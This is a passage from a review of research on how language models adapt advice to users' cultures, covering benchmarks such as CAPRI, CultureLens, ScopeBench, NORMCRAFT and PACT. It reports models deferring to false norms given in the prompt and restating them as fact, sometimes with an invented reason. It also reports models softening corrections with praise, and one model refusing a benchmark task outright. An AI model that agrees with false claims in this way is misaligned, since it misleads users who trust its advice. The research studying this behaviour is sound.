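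When the models had to choose an action, they likewise favoured confrontation more often with the persona than with the native language. The persona describes the model's role, so it isn't quite the same as a user's declared country. Won and Hu also didn't check which version real speakers would prefer.

### One user, two languages

If a user has stated an identity, switching languages shouldn't change who the model thinks it is talking to. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, define the failure formally. Let $M(u,x,l)$ be a model's answer to question $x$ from a user with identity $u$ in language $l$. The model shows cross-lingual cultural inconsistency if there are two languages for which

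$$M(u,x,l_1) \neq M(u,x,l_2)$$

The inequality refers to meaning, so a faithful translation counts as the same answer.

Suppose the system prompt describes the user as British, and the model answers the same everyday question about literature with "Shakespeare" in English and "Cervantes" in Spanish. Since the user description and the question are the same, the language must have caused the difference. A model that answered "Cervantes" in both languages would be consistent but would ignore the user's identity. Resck and colleagues therefore measure adherence to the stated identity separately from consistency.

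They tested three fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions from BLEnD in eight languages. Their score is a version of Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often a model gives the same answer in two languages, and $P_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. An unusable reply counts as matching no other answer, so a model can't raise its score by producing nonsense.

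| Model | Original, no nationality stated | Original, nationality stated | After training, no nationality stated | After training, nationality stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.409 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.424 | 0.484 | 0.473 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.664 |

Two languages gave the same answer roughly 48% of the time in the original Qwen model and roughly 69% in Gemma, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Stating a nationality barely helped, as answers matched it in only 42% of cases for Qwen, 50% for Llama and 58% for Gemma. This limits how far the audit's result generalises, because a label may affect a large commercial model's advice more than language does, yet matter less than language when a small model answers a quiz question.

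Resck and colleagues also read off the answer that each successive layer of the models would give. Answers typical of the country associated with the prompt's language became much more common in the later layers, at about the point where the models settled on an answer.

Their remedy, C-3PO, trains a model on its own majority view:

1. The model answers the same question in all eight languages.
2. The most common answer becomes the consensus, provided that at least two languages yield it and no other answer ties with it.
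3. For each language, the consensus answer becomes the preferred one in a training pair. The rejected one is whatever the model said in that language if it disagreed, or otherwise a random wrong option.
4. Training on these pairs makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

If a question drew "Shakespeare" in five languages, "Cervantes" in two and "Tolstoy" in one, training would push all eight towards Shakespeare.

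C-3PO raised kappa by 0.07 to 0.10 when the prompt stated no nationality, and by 0.05 to 0.09 when it stated one, which is the situation in the definition. On questions without answer options, consistency rose in 29 of 30 comparisons, 12 of them significantly. However, Llama's answers matched the stated nationality less often (43% instead of 50%), and its accuracy on cultural knowledge fell by 7.8 points for the countries covered in training. A variant that gives less weight to languages in which the model's answers are uncertain recovered most of both losses.

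A majority of languages could easily impose a dominant culture's answer on the rest, but no country's share moved by more than 1.2 percentage points in the trained models. The consensus answers did favour the United States, by up to 4.1 points more than the original models' answers. A more basic problem is that the training also makes answers more uniform for users who have stated no identity. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to the language is often right in that case. A Spanish speaker who asks only for a famous writer may well want Cervantes.

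### Recognising a background without using it

Users who don't say where they are from can still reveal it through a name, a shop or the format of a phone number. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models pick up such cues and whether they then act on them. They chose units of measurement because each country has a correct answer. For example, a French user who sends a picture of a thermometer should get an answer in Celsius, and an American user should get one in Fahrenheit.

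Each of the 4,992 English conversations in their dataset, CAPRI, belongs to one of ten countries and comes in versions with six levels of cues:

- the question alone
- a conversation with neutral wording, such as "an online platform"
- a conversation that stops after one cue, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac
- a conversation that stops after a second cue, such as a French phone number
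- the complete conversation with both cues
- the neutral conversation with "I am from France" added

Ideally, a model would consider every background the user might have and weight each by its probability:

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{B} P(y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the conversation, $B$ is a possible background, and $y$ is the answer. If the conversation makes it 90% likely that the user is French, the model should give Celsius nearly all the weight.

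The models were good at inferring the user's country but bad at using it to choose units. After one cue they named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units started at 30% to 60% correct, because a guess is often right, and improved much more slowly, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When Miao and colleagues instructed the models to work out the background before answering, the larger ones closed most or all of the gap, but the smaller ones still fell short.

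Translating some of the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese made the country obvious. Qwen3-VL-32B, the only model tested, still quoted US dollars 29% of the time when given only the question and 5% of the time after a full conversation with both cues.

Vaguer expressions have no correct answer (6 p.m. could be afternoon or evening), so the researchers measured how often a cue changed the model's answer. When the cues were implicit, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers changed more often for Brazil than for any other country (10.6% of cases), but when the user named the country, they changed least often for Brazil (6.1%). Implicit cues may work differently from naming the country, perhaps because they suggested Latin America in general, but the margins of error are too wide to be confident about Brazil's rank.

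Temperature units are an easy case, since using Celsius for a French user offends no one. A model that fails to infer that it should use Celsius for a French user may also fail to infer that it should soften a refusal for a Thai reader. But some failure to adapt is welcome when the convention is a social norm that the particular user might not share.

### Different cues for the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the reverse problem, in which a cue changes the answer even though the model hasn't identified the user's group. The study covered race and gender in the United States, using 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal problems. The right answer never depended on race or gender. The prompts signalled race through a first name, African American dialect,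 an earlier conversation with a user from the group, or an explicit label.

One study measured how far each cue to a user's race moved a model's answer to every prompt from its answer without a cue. The shifts caused by two different lists of names for Black users correlated at 0.99. Names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49 on average. The type of cue mattered more than the race it conveyed. The effects of the same type of cue correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users, while the effects of different types correlated at 0.66 within the same group.

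The choice of cue can reverse a study's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The count was the same for gender. A researcher who used a single cue would have reached a conclusion that contradicted the majority of cues in about a third of cases for race and a little under a quarter for gender.

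Models often don't recognise what a cue is meant to convey. GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black in 99% of cases with an explicit label, 9% to 36% with a name, about 10% with dialect and under 2% with an earlier conversation. These rates are far lower than in CAPRI, but a phone number is a much clearer sign of a country than a first name is of an American's race. OLMo 2, a fully open model, never inferred that a dialect speaker was Black, yet of the three models it showed the largest gaps between dialect and standard English, so it must have been reacting to the wording itself. Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's reading difficulty predicted the answer in all nine combinations.

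The study covers groups within one country, so its numbers don't transfer directly to Thai and Dutch users, but its method should. If a Thai name, a Thai passport and a mention of paying respect to an elder each produce a different refusal, a test that uses only names can't show how a model treats Thai users in general.

### When the request contains no other cue

Many requests mention no country, name or custom. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested which countries models choose in such cases. They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, such as "What values shape family life in region/place?", and put them to eight models in 24 languages. They told the models to be brief and choose the place themselves, then used another model to record the countries mentioned in their answers.

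The models' answers depended largely on the language of the prompt. Between 43% (Command R) and 78% (GPT-4o mini) of references were to countries where that language is official. This share also varied by language, from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Models referred to a wider range of countries in languages with more text on the web. By contrast, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier GPT models often answered from English-speaking culture when people asked in other languages.

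Among the remaining references, Japan was the most common country for five of the eight models and the United States for two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the two countries equally often. Japan ranked first for subjects such as food and the arts but third or fourth for politics and history.

To find out where this comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, in English only. Models that had learned only to predict text spread their references fairly evenly across countries. After post-training, most named more countries in total but concentrated their references on Japan and the United States. The developers of the OLMo models also released versions from the middle of post-training, so the researchers could locate the change. The largest shift came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers.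 For OLMo-2-7B, a measure of evenness that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at this stage and was 0.64 at the end. Later training restored some of the lost evenness in a larger version, but it didn't restore the original balance in any of the four OLMo models. The study doesn't identify which examples are responsible.

A model can use Japan as its most common example without following Japanese norms, and it seems it can also misjudge what Japanese people value. The models in CCD-Bench preferred Nordic advice. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire on cultural values and found that most were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. Seven of the eight moved towards a culture when the system prompt named it, but the models had trouble matching Japan and China.

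The language of a prompt affects which country a model talks about more than whose values it adopts. A question in Arabic will probably draw examples from Arab countries, but JEV's values stayed close to those of its American persona in nearly every set-up. A user who sees local examples could easily assume that the advice follows local norms too.

### Which cue deserves more trust

A declared identity is better evidence about the user than language. The user chose to state it, can see that it might affect the answer, and can correct it. People often use a language because they have to, as with the French legal letter in Luxembourg. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that moral judgements shifted with the language of the prompt in ways that only partly matched the cultures of the people who speak it. Language can also affect how heavily a model hedges, which has nothing to do with the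 user's norms.

Jeripity Venkata calls the strong response to a country label "sycophancy to stated identity", because a user can change the advice just by claiming a nationality. That seems too harsh for most requests, since someone who falsely claims to be Thai when asking how to decline a proposal mainly misleads themselves. A better objection is that the model can't infer a user's preferences from their origin. A user who writes "I am from India" may want advice that fits their family's expectations, or may want to get away from those expectations.

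The label also gives little information about the reader. For the user with the Thai passport, what matters most is how the colleague will take the refusal. Writing in Dutch is some evidence that the colleague reads Dutch, so the language may be a better cue to the audience than the passport, even though it is a weaker cue to the user's identity. If the user had mentioned that the colleague works in Bangkok, that should outweigh both the passport and the language.

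A model may stereotype the user whichever cue it relies on. Given a country name, it may apply its idea of a national average, which may be wrong or out of date. A country name is also a coarse cue because it doesn't specify which group within the country the user belongs to. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about students in each society and about its people in general, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.73 across societies for the average situation. Inferring whose norms apply from the user's language or name carries the same risk, and mistakes are harder to correct because the user may never learn that the model made an assumption.

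A model that ignores all the cues falls back on its default norms, which may also be the wrong ones. A better approach is to adapt according to how strong the cue is and how much harm a mistake could do. A single phone number is enough to justify using Celsius, but neither that nor "I am from India" is enough to justify telling someone to accept an arranged marriage.

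## How a norm stated in the prompt overrides what the model knows

If a user states the norm outright, the model doesn't have to guess it. The statement may give the model new information about the country if it is true, but a false statement may conflict with what the model learned in training. When that happens, the models that researchers have examined most closely usually follow the user's statement.

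Most of the evidence comes from CultureLens, which Arif and colleagues released in October 2026. In its Thai case, which is similar to the manager's note, a colleague has just presented a project plan with several errors, and one version of the prompt includes the statement that people generally criticise each other directly.

### How CultureLens works

Arif and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to turn Cultural Atlas profiles of 75 countries into 9,261 scenarios. DeepSeek first extracted individual norms from each profile. For each norm, it wrote a short situation that doesn't name the country, along with separate sentences stating the country, the norm and the norm's opposite. It then wrote two answers, one that fits the norm and one that fits the opposite. For the 3,495 scenarios in which the norm clearly served one of Schwartz's values, it also wrote a sentence about that value.

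In the record for Indonesia, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Cultural Atlas, Indonesians don't open gifts as soon as they receive them, so the reference answer is to set the present aside for later. The contradictory norm is that people open gifts immediately, so its answer is to open the present right away.

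The model always receives the situation and the question. What else it receives depends on the condition:

1. nothing
2. the country
3. the value
4. the true norm
5. the country and the value
6. the country and the true norm
7. the country, the value and the true norm
8. the country and the contradictory norm

The gift record has no value sentence, so it appears in only five of the eight. Suppose a model recommends opening the present when the prompt contains only the question, but setting it aside when the prompt also names Indonesia. The model must have learned something about Indonesian custom. If it goes back to recommending "open it" when the prompt adds that people open gifts immediately, the stated norm has overridden an answer the model could produce without it.

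Each condition has a forced-choice test between the two answers and an open-ended test. For the open-ended test, two other models judged whether the written advice matched the Cultural Atlas norm, without being shown which condition had produced it. Human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time, and when they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter.

### What a false norm does to the answer

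Arif and colleagues tested three fairly small open models. The table gives the share of their written answers that matched the Cultural Atlas norm.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

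All three models scored above 90% when the prompt stated a true norm. With a false norm, they did worse than with no cultural information, and every model's alignment fell in all 75 countries below its level when the prompt named only the country.

The high scores with a true norm are weak evidence of understanding, because Llama and Gemma followed false norms nearly as often. When the stated norm contradicted the answer the model would otherwise have given, Llama switched to a true norm in 85% of cases and to a false one in 74%. Gemma's figures were 85% and 77%. Only Qwen followed true norms much more often than false ones, at 85% and 49%.

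The models rarely hedged. Llama said that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite when the prompt gave only the country, but called it impolite when the prompt did. It restated the false norm as fact in 75% of its answers, Gemma in 85% and Qwen in 58%. Llama sometimes also made up a reason. In one forced choice, it said that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean, a reason the prompt had not mentioned.

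Following the contradictory norm is not always a mistake, though. In the gift record, the norm doesn't mention Indonesia. It comes after a sentence that places the party there, and a reader could take it as a description of this particular party or family. Qwen often seemed to interpret false norms that way. Of 15 sampled answers in which it followed a false norm, 12 attributed the norm to the prompt, and five also described the usual practice before deferring. In a scenario about Egypt, Qwen's answer mentioned that the eldest member of a household often carries weight but treated the prompt as overriding this. CultureLens counts such an answer as a failure, but it would satisfy a user who had meant to describe an unusual household. Llama's answer about Sweden can't be defended in the same way, because it made a false claim about the country.

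### Choosing the right answer and writing it

The models did much better at picking the right option than at writing their own answers. Given only the country, they picked the right option 76% to 87% of the time, while their written answers matched the norm 58% to 75% of the time. Even when a model had picked the right option, its written advice matched the norm in only 65% (Llama), 69% (Gemma) and 81% (Qwen) of cases.

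Many of the weaker written answers were incomplete rather than wrong. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks but left out family, which was central to the norm. The judges labelled such answers partially aligned, and they made up 9% to 18% of the country-only total. Counting them as successes would close much of the gap between the formats. The gap still matters in practice, because a Hungarian user who asked for advice would have got suggestions that left out family.

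When the prompt stated a false norm, forced-choice accuracy dropped to 36% for Llama, 29% for Gemma and 44% for Qwen. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models favoured the false option. But in 24% of cases for Llama and 19% for Gemma, the model picked the right option and still followed the false norm in its written advice. A forced-choice test on whether to criticise a Thai colleague directly or indirectly would therefore miss some cases where the model writes a blunt note.

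### The Anglophone default

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States much better than it fitted the other 70 countries. The difference was 22 to 26 percentage points in written answers and at most 11 points in forced-choice answers. Gemma's forced-choice answers were slightly worse for the Anglophone countries than for the others. Naming the country reduced the difference in written answers to between 7 and 9 points.

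Arif and colleagues read 45 answers to prompts that gave no cultural information, all of which conflicted with another country's norm. All but one recommended a definite practice, typically from direct, punctual and egalitarian office etiquette. The models advised using a colleague's first name, filling a silence in a meeting, and treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional. The manager's blunt note would fit this default fairly well, so a model may write it in that style without drawing on any knowledge of the Netherlands.

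The default also affects users who describe their own customs. For non-Anglophone countries, when a true norm differed from the default, the models followed the norm in 61% to 67% of cases if the prompt didn't name the country and in 88% to 92% if it did. When a prompt said that most people point with their chin, Gemma called the statement false and the question a trick, but it recommended pointing with the chin once the prompt mentioned Samoa. People from Anglophone countries need to name their country less often, because their norms matched the default in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 38% to 50% for everyone else.

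### Where the norm enters the model

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the custom, or because it learned the custom but didn't apply it. Arif and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations to distinguish between the two.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Llama has 32 layers, Gemma 48 and Qwen 64. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Attention lets the calculation at one token use information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt is especially informative because the model starts its answer from there.

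The first measurement was how far this state moves when the prompt names a country:

$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{none}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{none}} \rVert}$$

Here $h_{\text{country}}$ and $h_{\text{none}}$ are the states with and without the country, and the bars denote length. A small $\sigma$ means the model's state without the country was already close to its state with it. The United States had the smallest shift of the 75 countries in all three models. Naming the country also helped more for countries with larger shifts, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This supports the behavioural evidence for an Anglophone default and places the centre of that default in the United States.

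Next came a probe, a simple formula that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from hidden states:

$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}h + b$$

The probe takes the state $h$ and outputs a score $\hat{y}$, which should be high if the model is about to resist the false norm, meaning that its written answer will still match the Cultural Atlas. The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some records, then test the probe on records with different norms. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen resisting answer scores higher than a randomly chosen answer that doesn't resist. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

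The probe reached 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen before the model wrote any of its answer. A similar probe that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.65 to 0.68. So the outcome can largely be predicted before the answer begins, and the wording of the prompt doesn't explain this. Most of the signal remained when the prompt stated the false norm without naming a country (0.75 to 0.84). Whether a model resists the false norm seems to depend more on how it handles the claim in general than on how badly the claim fits Indonesia or Thailand.

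A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Qwen offers a good example. One internal feature predicted resistance with an AUROC of at least 0.83, yet switching it on raised resistance only from 46.2% to 49.5%. Arif and colleagues therefore also intervened on the norm itself, in two ways:

- Attention knockout stops the answer from drawing on the tokens of the norm, in some layers or in all of them. The norm stays in the prompt.
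- Norm erasure replaces the hidden states at the norm's tokens, after a chosen layer, with the average state of the text that describes the situation. Later layers then find nothing of the norm there.

Knocking out the norm in every layer raised resistance from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma. These are almost exactly the rates the models reached on the same records when the prompt stated no norm. Most of the effect came from a few layers near the middle, 12 to 15 in Llama and 18 to 23 in Gemma. Knocking out the norm in those layers alone produced 73% of the full effect in Llama and 86% in Gemma, while doing so in a later band of equal width had almost no effect.

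Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers erased the norm instead. Resistance rose from 47% to 77% when they erased it after layer 24, but to only 55% when they erased it after layer 36, because by then the model had already taken up most of the information it would use from the norm.

### Overridden, not missing

To find out whether each model already knew the correct norm, Arif and colleagues split the records by whether the model had answered correctly when given only the country. The table shows how often each model then resisted a false norm.

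| Records | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, ordinary prompt | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
| Known, norm blocked or erased | 88.9% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Not known, ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| Not known, norm blocked or erased | 13.9% | 25.8% | 22.9% |

Without the false norm in the prompt, the models nearly always gave the right answer on the known records and rarely did on the others. If they had lacked the knowledge, removing the norm would not have produced the right answer. On the known records, then, the models could have answered correctly all along, but the false norm overrode what they knew.

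This result is partly expected, because the known records are by definition those that the model gets right without a norm, and a model that can't read the norm is in nearly the same position. The interventions also show that the false norm acts through one limited route and leaves the rest of the prompt usable. Blocking the norm could undo any change it had made to the information about the country.

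Do the models at least register the mismatch? Arif and colleagues isolated the part of the hidden state that appears only when a country and a norm occur together:

$$I = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{norm}} + h_{\text{none}}$$

$I$ would be zero if the country and the norm had only separate effects. In the early layers, $I$ was nearly the same for true and false norms. From the middle layers on, the values diverged in all three models, so each model processes a norm that fits the country differently from one that doesn't. The difference predicted resistance only weakly in Llama and Gemma (an AUROC of 0.58 in both) and moderately in Qwen (0.73). Arif and colleagues conclude that the problem is how the models weigh a stated norm, and that teaching them more about countries would not fix it.

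### A guide, a rumour or a doubt

Small changes to what surrounded the false norm had a very large effect on how often the models resisted it, even though the norm's wording stayed the same.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Plain statement after the country | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
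| Plain statement before the country | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen's advantage disappeared when the norm had a source. It seems to discount unsourced claims more than the other models do, but it was no better at detecting that a guide was wrong.

The models gave the guide so much weight that their own knowledge hardly counted. Trusting a guide more than a rumour is sensible, since the benchmark's own answers come from a guide to local customs. But giving it too much weight is a problem for chatbots that search the web or a company's files and add the passages they find to the prompt, because those passages usually come with a title or an organisation's name. Arif and colleagues infer that models are least able to reject errors in retrieved material, though they tested only the one-line attribution and no documents.

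Qwen resisted the false norm in 91% of cases when the user expressed doubt about it, well above the roughly 75% it got right when given only the country. Part of this improvement may come from the doubt itself, which strongly hints that the norm is false. The researchers tested these ways of presenting a norm only with false norms. A model might just as easily reject a true norm when the user sounds unsure of it, and so give a wrong answer to a user who was right.

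*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a similar pattern for general knowledge in seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its prompts, users made a false statement from an exam subject, such as anatomy or astronomy, and asked for reading material on it. The models objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. When they objected, they often mixed the correction with praise or agreement. A study with 300 people suggested that these mixed answers may leave the false belief in place. A model can therefore resist a false norm without clearly telling the user that it is false.

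### Do larger models check the claim?

Large commercial models may resist a norm stated in the prompt more often than the three models in CultureLens, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The closest evidence comes from *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models from seven developers on 5,671 false statements about whom a norm applies to. Some statements presented a local custom, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, as binding on everyone. Others credited a custom to the wrong country, or described a universal protection, such as the ban on torture, as local.

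ScopeBench explicitly asked the models to assess each statement's accuracy, which should make errors easier to resist than in CultureLens. Excluding one model that systematically refused the task, the models still gave harmful answers to between 29% and 51% of the statements. An answer counted as harmful if it accepted the error or corrected it with further misinformation. As in CultureLens, models did not always use what they knew. Six models could tell universal norms from local ones more than 97% of the time when Liang and colleagues asked them to classify the norms directly, but they still gave harmful answers to 40% to 42% of the false statements.

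The exact rates are uncertain, partly because GPT-5.5 both wrote the false statements and judged the answers. To make errors hard to spot, Liang and colleagues also attributed customs to the wrong country within the same region. A custom recorded in one country may well hold in a neighboring one, so some answers counted as harmful could be correct.

The tendency to agree also appears outside English and these benchmarks. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) found that most models it tested readily accepted true statements about Persian culture but failed to reject false ones.

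### Supplying norms on purpose

If models follow stated norms so closely, developers can use this to improve their answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, did so with two separate models. The first, the norm generator $G$, reads the request $x$ and writes up to three relevant norms. The second, the responder $R$, reads both the request and the norms, and writes the answer $y$:

$$\hat{n} = G(x), \qquad \hat{y} = R(x, \hat{n})$$

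Only the generator is trained. Its 1,290 training examples come from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions. Each example describes a person who has not yet acted, has followed the norm, or has broken it, and the generator has to infer the norm in every case. This should keep it from assuming that whatever someone does is the local custom. Because the responder stays unchanged, a developer can use the same generator with many models.

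On SafeWorld, a benchmark of questions based on cultural norms, a small Qwen responder mentioned the relevant norm in 52% of its answers on its own and in 77% with the generator's help. The share of its cultural claims that matched the reference norm rose from 32% to 53%. All 14 responders that Zhang and colleagues tested on SafeWorld improved on both measures, and the smallest gained the most. The generator's specific training may matter less than these figures suggest. When two people scored the answers to 50 of the questions, an untrained generator shown three examples did slightly better than the trained one, though the difference was well within the noise.

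The danger is that the responder will treat a wrong norm as it treats a right one. The results from CultureLens allow a rough estimate of how reliable the generator has to be. Let $q$ be the share of supplied norms that are true, and let $a_0$, $a_T$ and $a_F$ be the shares of good answers with the country alone, with a true norm and with a false one. Supplying norms helps only if

$$q\,a_T + (1-q)\,a_F > a_0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{a_0 - a_F}{a_T - a_F}$$

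Based on the figures in the first table, the norms have to be right more than 54% of the time for Llama, 61% for Gemma and 60% for Qwen. If a false norm comes with the authority of a guide, the threshold for Qwen rises to roughly 77%. These thresholds are probably too strict for NORMCRAFT, because a generator's mistakes will often be vague or irrelevant rather than the exact opposite of the truth. NORMCRAFT's gains on SafeWorld suggest that its norms do more good than harm on average, but a user can still get confident advice based on an invented custom.

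Zhang and colleagues list this risk among their limitations. Their generator produces norms without confidence estimates. The SafeWorld responder's prompt does include a warning that the background knowledge "may be incomplete or wrong". A similar expression of doubt helped in CultureLens, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the effect of their warning. They also recommend that applications let users contest a generated norm, which requires showing users the norm.

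NORMCRAFT has no method for resolving conflicts between norms either. For SafeWorld questions that don't identify the country, the generator's instructions call for two or three norms from different plausible cultures, and the responder has to decide how to use them. For the manager's request, a good generator would write one accurate sentence about Dutch criticism and another about Thai criticism, which would state the manager's problem more clearly but not solve it.

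### Training a model to resist

Arif and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to try to correct how models weigh a stated norm against what they know. They trained one version of each model on prompts that named only the country. A second version was also trained on prompts with values, true norms and false norms, and learned to correct the false ones. The table shows the results for Llama, including a third version that the next paragraphs explain.

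| Version of Llama | Country only | True norm | False norm | Does what a person asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 93.3% | 17.3% | 74.9% |
| Trained on countries | 70.4% | 99.6% | 5.7% | 71.9% |
| Also trained to correct false norms | 70.1% | 86.9% | 85.4% | 25.6% |
| Also trained to follow requests | 70.6% | 90.7% | 82.7% | 100.0% |

Training on information about countries improved the unaided answers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but made them even more likely to accept false norms stated in the prompt. This supports the view that more knowledge doesn't solve the problem. Training on corrections raised the three models' rate of resisting false norms to between 85% and 92%. It worked equally well for eight countries that the researchers had held back from training, so the models had apparently learned a general way of treating stated norms. But they also followed true norms 5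 to 6 percentage points less often than the original models.

The last column shows a much larger loss. Here the researchers replaced the false norm with a wish expressed by someone in the scenario. For example, a host in Japan asks a guest to keep their shoes on this evening. The host makes no claim about Japanese custom, so there is nothing to correct, and the considerate thing is to keep the shoes on. The original Llama went along with such requests about three times in four. After it learned to correct false norms, it went along with them only one time in four. Gemma fell from 84% to 36%, and Qwen from 84% to 21%.

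Adding 4,491 examples of genuine requests to Llama's training repaired the damage. The model then did what the person asked in every test case, and in 99% of cases it also mentioned the usual custom. The added training also lowered its resistance to false norms from 80% to 67% when the prompt named no country. Because the requests all had a recognisable form and none was a false claim in disguise, the perfect score doesn't show that the model can tell a wish from a claim in ordinary conversation.

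### When the stated norm is true

CultureLens treats the Cultural Atlas profile as the right answer, which is reasonable for a claim about a whole country. But users often know something more specific. An Indonesian user might write, "In my family we open presents straight away. What should I do with this one?" This contradicts the country profile but can still be true, because people within a culture differ. It also differs from the host's request, because it describes a family's custom rather than one person's wish. Arif and colleagues tested claims about countries and the wishes of individuals, but not the customs of a family, a town or a workplace.

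A model that has learned to correct departures from the profile could easily tell this user how Indonesians behave. Arif and colleagues themselves warn that such a model may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. Deferring too readily to the user is often a milder error, because people are rarely wrong about their own home. The model has the most reason to push back when the user doesn't know the place, such as a visitor who is about to act on something from a travel site. Wording such as "in my family" or "I read that Indonesians" usually shows which kind of user is asking, and a training set could include both kinds, since they call for different treatment.

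Both norms stated in the manager's note are true, so a model shouldn't resist either one. A model trained to correct whatever contradicts the named country might tell the manager that blunt criticism isn't customary in Thailand and ignore the Dutch half of the request. CultureLens doesn't test how a model would weigh two true norms, because each prompt pairs one country with one false claim.

It does give a reason to worry about sentence order, because a false norm had much more influence when it came after the country than before it. If order has the same effect with true norms, the manager could unintentionally get a gentler note by mentioning Thailand last, or a blunter one by mentioning the Netherlands last. Researchers could test this with the existing records by pairing two countries whose norms conflict, stating both norms, and swapping their order.

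## When personal preference and local custom disagree

A user can know the local custom and still not want to follow it. The employee in Bangkok who dislikes hints already knows how Thais usually criticise a senior colleague, and wants to tell this one outright that his figures are wrong. The chatbot has to weigh the custom against the employee's wish, and more knowledge of Thailand won't help much with that.

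In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) measured whether models favor local custom or personal preference when the two conflict. Their benchmark, PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), contains 318,720 short dilemmas in which a model must choose one.

### How PACT sets up the choice

Every dilemma involves an actor, who has to decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country sets the local norm. In one, the actor is a young visitor from Niger who has just eaten in a restaurant in the United States, and the receiver is an older American, presumably the server. The visitor can tip 15 to 20%, the custom for good service, or round the bill to the nearest dollar.

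Besides the situation, each dilemma gives both people a country, an age group, a gender and a wish, which is either the custom or the personal option. The model then decides whether the actor should follow the culture or may follow the preference. The wishes come in three configurations:

| Who wants to depart from the custom | The actor wants to | The receiver wants the actor to |
|---|---|---|
| Only the actor | Round the bill | Tip 15 to 20% |
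| Only the receiver | Tip 15 to 20% | Round the bill |
| Both | Round the bill | Round the bill |

PACT fills in the configurations so mechanically that one has a server who would rather have the smaller tip, which is hard to imagine. The case where both people want to depart from the custom is still useful, because neither loses anything if they do.

The customs come from NormAd and CultureAtlas, a Wikipedia-based dataset separate from the Cultural Atlas. GPT-4o wrote a competing preference for each custom, and annotators judged 96% of a sample of 200 to be plausible. Borah and colleagues then varied both people's ages and genders, and whether the actor came from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one.

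### Which models follow the custom

| Model | Preference allowed, CultureAtlas | Preference allowed, NormAd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 1% |

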